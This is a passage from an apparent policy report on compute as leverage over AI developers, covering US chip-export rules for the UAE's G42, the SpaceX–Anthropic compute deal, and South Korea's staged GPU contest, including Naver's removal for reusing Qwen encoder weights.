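For G42 it lasted less than eight months. On 10 July 2026 the department exempted the UAE government and approved companies from needing licences, according to Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*. The approved companies included G42 and its subsidiary Core42. The department cited the UAE's help against Iran, including during the American and Israeli strikes that began in February, and its trade with the US and investments there. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* also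 describes the wider access as a reward for military support.

None of these reasons concerns what G42 did with its first chips. If the US government would have opened the market to thank an ally regardless, G42 gained nothing by complying with the conditions. But the discovery of smuggling might have blocked the July rule, in which case the licences did put some pressure on the company. The public record does not show whether it would have.

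*The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) says it is unclear what the US received in return for relaxing the export controls. Core42's chief executive disagrees with critics of the change, and the company expects it to strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). Security may well improve if the companies cooperate more closely with American suppliers. But if they no longer need licences, the threat of being refused the next one can't be the cause of that improvement.

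In the rule, the US government also promises to "favorably review" applications involving MGX, an investment firm backed by the UAE, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren objected and called for the commerce secretary to testify about possible national security risks. Promising favourable review lowers w, the chance of refusal after a breach, before anyone knows how the applicant will behave.

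The July rule covers only the UAE, so it did not lift the licence requirement for Humain. The US could restore the requirement for G42 with another rule. Restoring it would be harder than leaving an application unanswered, because officials would have to act publicly against an ally. It would also not bring back the chips already in Abu Dhabi.

### When the supplier is a private company

An early paper, *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), suggested that cloud companies could enforce rules for the state, much as airlines check passengers' identities and refuse boarding to some of them. Cloud companies would secure developers' models, keep records of large customers, verify what they were doing, and restrict access for those that broke the rules. The proposal built on an American executive order on AI that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

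Heim and colleagues found that cloud companies could probably recognise a large training run from bills and basic technical data, but could not tell whether the customer ran a particular safety test. A cloud company could therefore cut off a developer that skipped a test, but somebody else would have to discover the breach.

Private suppliers have since gained a great deal of power over developers, though their published contracts provide for its use for other purposes. In a May 2026 post quoted by Willison, Musk wrote about reclaiming compute from Anthropic and also promised compute to AI companies "taking the right steps to ensure it is good for humanity". The terms that Cape Fear Advisors cites from both companies' filings contain no such condition.

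The agreements let either side leave on 90 days' notice, originally after the first three months. The two companies have since enlarged the deal to as much as $120.5 billion, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity. They also postponed the exit, so neither can give notice until January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other. The earliest possible exits are therefore early April and the end of May 2027.

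SpaceX doesn't have to give a reason for using this right, so it could use it against a developer whose conduct it dislikes even without a clause about harm. But if Musk had decided in early November 2026 that Anthropic was harming humanity, SpaceX would still have had to supply it for roughly five months under one agreement and seven under the other. Anthropic could have trained and released another model in that time.

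Whether SpaceX would carry out the threat depends on whether other customers would take Anthropic's capacity. SpaceX told American regulators in June that it could easily redeploy that capacity because frontier compute was so scarce. According to Kowalski (2026), in *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*, Musk says Google already pays SpaceX $920 million a month and wants more. But Google, too, can leave on 90 days' notice from 2027. If the shortage ended, refusing to supply Anthropic would cost SpaceX much more. One unnamed customer, which Bloomberg has reported is Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

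Anthropic would also have a lot of compute to replace. The $120.5 billion is about a fifth of the $542 billion to $567 billion in compute commitments that Forlini reports, or about 15% of the roughly $800 billion that Mowshowitz counts. Yet Anthropic may be the one to leave. When reports in November suggested that it might stop renting after mid-2027, Musk replied that SpaceX would gladly take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026). Both companies have an interest in appearing not to need each other.

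A developer can also lose private compute for reasons unrelated to its conduct, and one that expects this has less reason to earn compute by good conduct. Musk said that "if compute gets super tight" SpaceX might need its chips back, though he promised Anthropic a reasonable way out, The Next Web reports. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which both supply it and compete with it, could put their own needs first. The investor Gene Munster gave the SpaceX deal an 80% chance of lasting two years and attributed the remaining risk to Musk changing his mind (Roytburg 2026, *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*).

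A state could still strengthen its threat by passing a law that requires private suppliers to refuse developers in breach. Five companies own 71% of AI compute, so a law binding them would close much of the market to those developers. In the first example, the start-up would lose the state's free million hours, worth $8 million to it, and be unable to replace them. It would also lose the million hours it buys elsewhere, each of which is worth $3 more to it than it pays. V − O would rise from $5.75 million to $11 million, and the largest breach deterred would rise from $1.86 million to about $3.6 million.

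The same law would nearly double a compliant developer's loss from a false finding, so an independent appeal becomes more important. Heim and colleagues also warn that AI work could move to countries with weaker oversight unless many governments took part. Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory get their chips from their parent companies. The researchers wanted the rules to cover this in-house supply too, but a company would then have to cut off its own laboratory, and a regulator would have to check that it had done so.

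## South Korea's staged GPU competition, 2025–2026

South Korea's science ministry lends GPUs to competing AI developers for about six months at a time and reviews their models before lending more. It wants the contest, called the Independent AI Foundation Model project, to produce Korean foundation models, which are general-purpose models that other companies can build on. In January 2026 the ministry removed one team for breaking a contest rule, although the team had scored well enough to continue.

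### From five teams to two

In August 2025 the ministry chose five consortia, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research. The consortia were to share support worth 200 billion won (about $150 million), according to *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project*, a report in The Korea Times. Upstage is a start-up, and the other four leaders belong to larger companies.

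The Asia Business Daily's *Only the Top 2 Will Survive* describes the original plan, under which the ministry would review the teams every six months and drop one each time until two remained in 2027. The contest has roughly followed that plan.

| Date | Decision | Teams left |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | The ministry selects five teams | 5 |
| January 2026 | It removes Naver Cloud and NC AI after the first review | 3 |
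| Early 2026 | It gives the vacant place to Motif Technologies | 4 |
| August 2026 | It removes Motif after the second review | 3 |
| February 2027 (planned) | It will remove one more team after the third review | 2 |

The last review has been delayed. In January 2026 the ministry expected to name the two finalists by the end of the year. By October, according to 이 (2026), in *[일문일답] 독파모 끝까지 간다…"프론티어 AI 사업 별도 추진*, the third stage was scheduled to run from September to the end of January, and the ministry expected to finish the review in mid-February 2027.

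Both reviews so far allotted 40 points to benchmarks (standard tests of a model's abilities), 35 to expert assessment and 25 to user assessment. In the first review, ten outside experts read the teams' technical reports and training logs, and 49 specialist users tried services built on the models. LG AI Research scored highest, with 90.2 points against an average of 79.7, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*.

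Safety counted for little in these scores. One set of benchmarks in the second review was worth 15 points and covered seven areas, including safety (서, 2026, *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*). If the areas counted equally, safety was worth about two points out of 100, and a team could make up for a poor safety result with a higher mathematics score.

### One thousand GPUs for each team

In August 2026 the ministry announced about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips for the three surviving teams, up from 768 in the first half of the year. It was unclear whether each team would get 1,000 or the three would share them.

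The ministry's cost estimate suggests that each team gets 1,000 GPUs. Choi Dong-won, a ministry official, put six months' rent at about 40 billion won for each team and 120 billion won for all three, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]*. For 1,000 GPUs running day and night, that is roughly 9,100 won, or $6.80, per GPU hour. If the three teams shared 1,000 GPUs, the rent would exceed $20 per GPU hour, almost four times what Anthropic pays SpaceX.

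Ryu Je-myung, the second vice minister of science, has since removed most of the doubt. At a briefing in October, he spoke of supplying "GPU 1000장씩" (1,000 GPUs each), according to 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]*.

In the third stage, each team receives about 4.4 million GPU hours, worth roughly $30 million. That is three times the largest grant in the 2026 British call.

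### The independence rule and Naver's encoder

The ministry wants models that do not depend on foreign technology. Its call for proposals required teams to develop their model in Korea, from design to pre-training (the long first phase of training), and to avoid licensing problems with other companies' models. Fine-tuning a foreign model (training it a little further for a new purpose) did not qualify.

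Naver Cloud presented its model, HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think, at the end of December 2025. It was the only one of the five that handled images, video and sound as well as text. Such a model needs encoders, which turn pictures or sound into numbers the rest of the model can process. Naver had taken the weights of its vision encoder from Qwen, an openly released model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

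Outsiders exposed the reuse by comparing the published weights. The Asia Business Daily reports that they found high cosine similarity between Naver's encoder and Qwen's. Cosine similarity treats each list of weights as an arrow and measures how closely the two point in the same direction. Training normally starts from random numbers, so two encoders trained separately should end up with quite different weights.

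Naver acknowledged using the encoder and defended it as a technical choice that made the model more stable. It said it had its own vision technology and could swap in its own encoder later. It compared the foundation model to a brain and the encoder to an optic nerve. Critics answered that the encoder also determines which parts of an image matter, and industry sources said it made up about 12% of the model's weights.

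The ministry allowed teams to use open-source designs but required them to reset the weights and train them again. Naver had kept the encoder's weights frozen, so its own training never changed them. Ryu said that Naver had disclosed this in its technical report, according to Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project as Naver Cloud Fails* (2026). The ministry said that Naver had not asked about encoders in advance and that its explanation came too late to count.

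The ministry had planned to remove one team but removed two. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation* (2026) reports that scores alone would have eliminated only NC AI.

It is less clear that Naver knew it was breaking a rule. A week before the decision, a ministry official told The Asia Business Daily that there were no specific criteria for building a model "from scratch". At the briefing, Ryu did not directly answer a reporter who asked whether a threshold for disqualification had existed from the start. Naver's disclosure in its own report suggests that it either read the rule differently or thought the ministry would tolerate the encoder.

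Experts disagreed about the rule. Lee Seong-yeop of Korea University, quoted in DigitalToday, found the decision predictable because the state wants to use these models in national infrastructure. Lee Kyung-jeon of Kyung Hee University thought the legal right to modify and run a model independently was what mattered, regardless of who had trained its parts. On that view, Naver's encoder did little harm, because an openly licensed copy keeps working even if the encoder's maker stops cooperating.

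Around the same time, Upstage faced a similar accusation of copying a Chinese model. Its chief executive held a public verification, which revealed errors in the accuser's statistics, and the accuser apologised. Anyone can compare published weights, so copied components are unusually easy to find, but a poor comparison can also lead to a false accusation. If Upstage had not rebutted the claim quickly, it might have lost its place despite complying with the rules.

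### What the refusal cost Naver

Naver lost no GPUs in January because the state was not lending it any. Naver Cloud and SK Telecom had won a separate tender to supply GPUs to the project, and the ministry lent GPUs only to the other three teams. The two suppliers would become eligible to borrow them in the second half of 2026, after their leases to the state ended.

Naver therefore gave up a chance of later support. Suppose it had stayed in the competition and had the same odds as its rivals, three in four at the second review and two in three at the third. At current rents, the third stage is worth 40 billion won and a further year for a finalist about 80 billion. Naver's expected loss would then be 0.75 × 40 + 0.5 × 80 = 70 billion won, or about $52 million. It also lost help with training data and the chance to call itself one of the state's official "K-AI" companies.

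The penalty was smaller than even this suggests, because the ministry immediately offered the vacant place to any capable company, including those it had just removed. Ryu promised that first-round results would have "no impact whatsoever" on a team that reapplied. The new team would get as much time and as many GPUs as the others. Naver could have trained its own encoder and applied again.

Naver chose not to make a second attempt, and told DigitalToday that it was not considering one. Its decision gives a rough upper bound on what a new place was worth to it, whereas the loss that the Kenyan rose growers took to honour a contract gave a lower bound on what the relationship was worth to them. Allowing for the chance of not getting it, a new place was worth less to Naver than the trouble of changing the model and the possible embarrassment of failing again.

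Naver's own data centres can be only part of the reason companies declined to try again. NC AI also declined, though it had been borrowing GPUs from the state, and so did Kakao, which had failed to win a place in 2025. Some of these companies may have doubted that they would win.

The ministry did not penalise Naver for the breach in its other dealings with the company. In June 2026 it chose Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS and the education and cloud company Elice to buy and run GPUs under a 2.08 trillion won state programme. Naver is to install 4,120 of the 9,704 chips, more than either of the others (최, 2026, *정부, 초당 '3경 5000조번 연산' 베라루빈 등 최신 GPU 1만장 공급*). The chips are for a state-funded service and are not being given to Naver's model developers. But five months after removing Naver from the contest, the ministry was relying on it for four times as many chips as it lends to any team in the contest.

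There are sensible reasons to keep the contest separate from the supply programme. An unsuitable encoder doesn't show that a company can't run a data centre, and few Korean companies can install thousands of GPUs. Barring Naver from the supply programme would also have been a harsh response to a disclosed breach of a vague rule. But a large company that expects the programmes to stay separate will weigh the benefit of a breach only against losing its place in the contest, because its other business with the state is not at risk.

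### Removing teams on merit

NC AI lost its place in the contest because it missed the benchmark threshold. Like Naver, which lost its place for breaking a condition, it had ten days to appeal and could compete for the vacancy. Breaking a condition therefore carried no greater penalty than following the rules but building a weaker model.

Motif, a small research company, took the vacant place. Its Motif 3 model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an international composite of several benchmarks, against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG AI Research. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reports that this put it tenth in the world. The ministry still removed Motif in August, citing lower marks for usability.

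The ministry published the detailed results after Motif demanded them. They appear in *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순* (최, 안 and 서, 2026).

| Team | Benchmarks (40) | Experts (35) | Users (25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Motif at first accepted its removal. Nine days later it objected, questioning how the ministry had converted benchmark results into points and whether the expert and user assessments were fair, according to Seoul Shinmun's *모티프 “성능 지표 1등인데 독파모 탈락”… 평가기준 공개 요청·이의 신청* (2026).

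The method of converting index scores into points affected which team was eliminated. The index was worth 25 points, and the ministry appears to have given each team a quarter of its index score, which reduced Motif's 16-point lead over LG to four points. If the ministry had instead given the best team all 25 points and scaled the others in proportion, Motif would have finished with about 78.9 points and LG with about 77.6, and LG would have been eliminated. Neither method is obviously wrong, and the ministry said that no team had objected when it announced the final scoring plan.

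The agency running the contest dismissed Motif's objection on 10 September. The notice reportedly addressed none of Motif's points and gave no detailed reasons, though the ministry promised to explain separately (김, 2026, *모티프 독파모 이의제기 기각…정부, 구체적 사유는 추후 설명*). Motif had already ruled out returning for the third stage, whatever the outcome.

Motif broke no known condition. Its rivals could see that a company might follow the rules, build the strongest model by one respected measure, and still lose its GPUs over a disputed formula and get no reasons on appeal. A developer that drew this lesson would expect compliance to give its next allocation less protection than the ministry might hope.

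### How a knockout contest blurs the reward for compliance

At least one team loses at each review in the Korean contest, even if every team complies with the conditions, whereas a provider in an ordinary renewal can reward every developer that complies. A Korean team can therefore lose an allocation through a breach only if it would otherwise have won it.

The start-up in the earlier worked example had $6 million at stake, and the threat deterred it from breaches worth up to $1.94 million. If the start-up were in a contest like the third stage, where a compliant team has a two-in-three chance of surviving on merit, that limit would fall by a third, to about $1.3 million.

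A breach may also help the start-up win. Suppose it skips its safety tests and spends the time and compute on further training, which raises its chance of surviving on merit from 67% to 75%. The limit then drops to about $1.1 million. If the provider is also known to refuse only 20% of the developers it finds in breach, the start-up has a 66% chance of staying in the contest if it breaches and 65% if it complies, so the prospect of more compute would slightly encourage the breach.

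Something like this could have happened with Naver's encoder. Borrowed weights saved the company work and helped it offer abilities that no rival had, which may have improved its scores. The ministry kept that advantage from counting by making independence a condition that no score could offset. In the second review, it kept a minimum check on independence alongside the experts' scoring. It could treat safety tests the same way instead of adding them to the score.

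In a knockout contest, the threat of withholding future GPUs is weakest for the teams doing worst, because a developer that expects to lose the next review already treats its current allocation as its last. All five original teams had proposed to release their models openly for commercial use, but once the ministry removes a team, the ministry can no longer enforce such a promise by withholding GPUs in the contest.

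The contest makes refusal easier, however. The ministry had always intended to drop a team in January, and companies were waiting for the place. Ryu said that if too few good applicants had come forward, the ministry might have given more resources to the three remaining teams. An official can therefore remove a violator without cancelling a national project or leaving many chips idle, a convenient option that development banks rarely had.

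A provider could keep some of that advantage without making compliant teams lose everything by guaranteeing each of them a modest allocation for the next stage and letting them compete for the rest. That would spread the chips more thinly, and the ministry now considers thin spreading a fault of the present design.

### What the finalists can expect in 2027

The strength of threats about the third review depends on what the two winners will get. In January 2026 the ministry said it would support the finalists through 2027. On 18 August, the day the ministry removed Motif, Ryu told reporters that whether to continue that support in its current form was "under a comprehensive review", according to The Asia Business Daily (2026).

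Ryu traced the change to April, when Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos Preview model. The ministry spent the next two months consulting companies and experts, and they agreed that competition had escalated and that Korea would have to concentrate its resources to keep up. Critics had also complained that the contest was slow to produce a winner and divided chips among several teams in the meantime, according to 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*.

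The ministry therefore planned a separate project to build a frontier model, with an equity investment of 4.7 trillion won. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that 3.9 trillion won of this would go towards 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs and 800 billion towards training data. Private investors would have to match the state's money. Supporting two finalists for all of 2027 at the current rate would cost about 160 billion won, so the state's share of the new project is about 29 times as much. The comparison is inexact because the frontier money would buy chips outright.

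Rumours spread in September that the ministry would cancel the original contest. The science minister denied them on Facebook on 30 September. Two days later Ryu said that the ministry would still choose two finalists but had not decided whether to support them as originally planned. That night the ministry clarified that the finalists would get the planned fourth round of support, including GPUs, and that the frontier project would be separate.

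The ministry has so far delivered compute to the teams that passed its reviews, and it increased the number of chips for the third stage. The reward after that stage is in doubt. Ryu had a reasonable case for changing course, since a small lead over other Korean models may matter little if foreign ones are pulling away. But a developer deciding whether to comply with a burdensome condition cares about the chance of receiving the compute, and any reason for not delivering it, good or bad, lowers that chance.

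Ryu acknowledged part of the problem. He said the finalists had legitimate expectations and that the ministry was considering giving them some advantage in the frontier selection. He also said that concern for two companies must not distort how the state allocated its resources. The ministry was in much the same position as an aid agency that finds a better use for money it has already promised.

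The frontier project could give the ministry more leverage over these developers than ever. The ministry plans to use the results of the third review when it selects companies for investment, perhaps as early as February 2027. Finalists will not get a place automatically, and the ministry wants to admit other companies, including start-ups. In October it had not settled the selection criteria, so a team could not know whether past compliance would count in its favour.

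The ministry planned to invite applications in December, two months before choosing the finalists. An industry expert who had helped judge the contest said participants were bound to be confused when a new project began before the old one had finished (이, 2026, *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*).

The legislature also had to approve the money. On 2 December the National Assembly created the fund that is to pay for the frontier project but cut the fund's planned spending by 6.4 trillion won, according to 박 (2026), in *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증*. It is unclear how much of the cut falls on the project. After the vote, 김 (2026), in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요*, put the AI budget at 9.4 trillion won, about what the science ministry had requested in September, which suggests that the Assembly kept most of the money in place.

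If the ministry invests the whole sum at once, it will give up the leverage it would have by investing in stages. It has not announced any plan to release the chips in parts or tie them to safety conditions.

### The deterrence condition, term by term

The table applies the terms of the deterrence condition to Naver in January 2026 and to Upstage before the third review. Upstage borrows its GPUs from the state and is the only start-up left, so it probably has the most to lose.

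| Term | Naver, January 2026 | Upstage, before February 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from breach (G) | An encoder it did not have to train, and abilities no rival offered | Depends on the condition; a higher score could decide the contest |
| Chance of detection (p) | Close to 1, because the weights and the report were public | High for copied weights, lower for weak security or a hidden incident |
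| Chance of a false finding (f) | Higher than necessary, because "from scratch" had no set criteria | Perhaps lower, if the ministry publishes clear criteria |
| Chance of refusal (w) | The ministry refused, but allowed a fresh application at once | Fairly high while two acceptable rivals remain |
| Chance of delivery (q) | Good for the next stage | In doubt for 2027 |
| Value at stake (V − O) | Small, since Naver supplied GPUs itself | Up to about 80 billion won |

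Discounting matters less here than in many programmes, because the reviews come about six months apart.

Suppose Upstage would lose 80 billion won by missing the 2027 support and has a two-in-three chance of winning on merit. With the other probabilities from the worked example, the threat would deter breaches worth up to about 17 billion won, or $13 million. If Upstage saw only a 50% chance of the support arriving as promised, the limit would fall below 10 billion won. The ministry's weeks of uncertainty could therefore have reduced its leverage by nearly half, although nobody has measured how much the teams' expectations changed.

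The Naver case is the most informative about w. Officials were willing to remove a famous company whose scores were high enough to pass, which is unexpected given the record of development lending. But other teams were waiting to replace Naver, and its GPUs were never part of the loan. Officials have not yet had to refuse a team that they could not easily replace. If two of the three current teams broke a serious condition, the ministry would have to either continue with a single finalist or be lenient.

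The removal is also weak evidence of whether the threat changed anyone's conduct. It followed a breach that the prospect of later GPUs had not prevented, perhaps because Naver did not need them or because it did not think it was breaking a rule. In the second case, the threat could not have deterred it.

The ministry announced no removals for borrowed weights after the second review. Naver's example may have made the teams more careful. But three of the four had already passed the independence check in January, and Motif joined when the encoder was public knowledge, so they might have complied even without fear of losing GPUs. Nobody can observe what they would have done if the ministry had let Naver stay.

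Safety conditions would be harder to enforce this way, because a breach may leave no trace in the published weights. The independence review also came at a convenient time, after the model was finished but before the ministry had lent the next batch of chips.

The ministry has begun to address the vagueness of the first review. It is discussing the third-stage criteria with the three teams and plans to have each team sign a confirmation that it understands them. This should make it harder for a team to claim a misunderstanding and less likely that officials punish a team for breaking a rule it could not have known. But by the October briefing, about a month into the third stage, the teams were still training their models without knowing exactly how the ministry would judge them.
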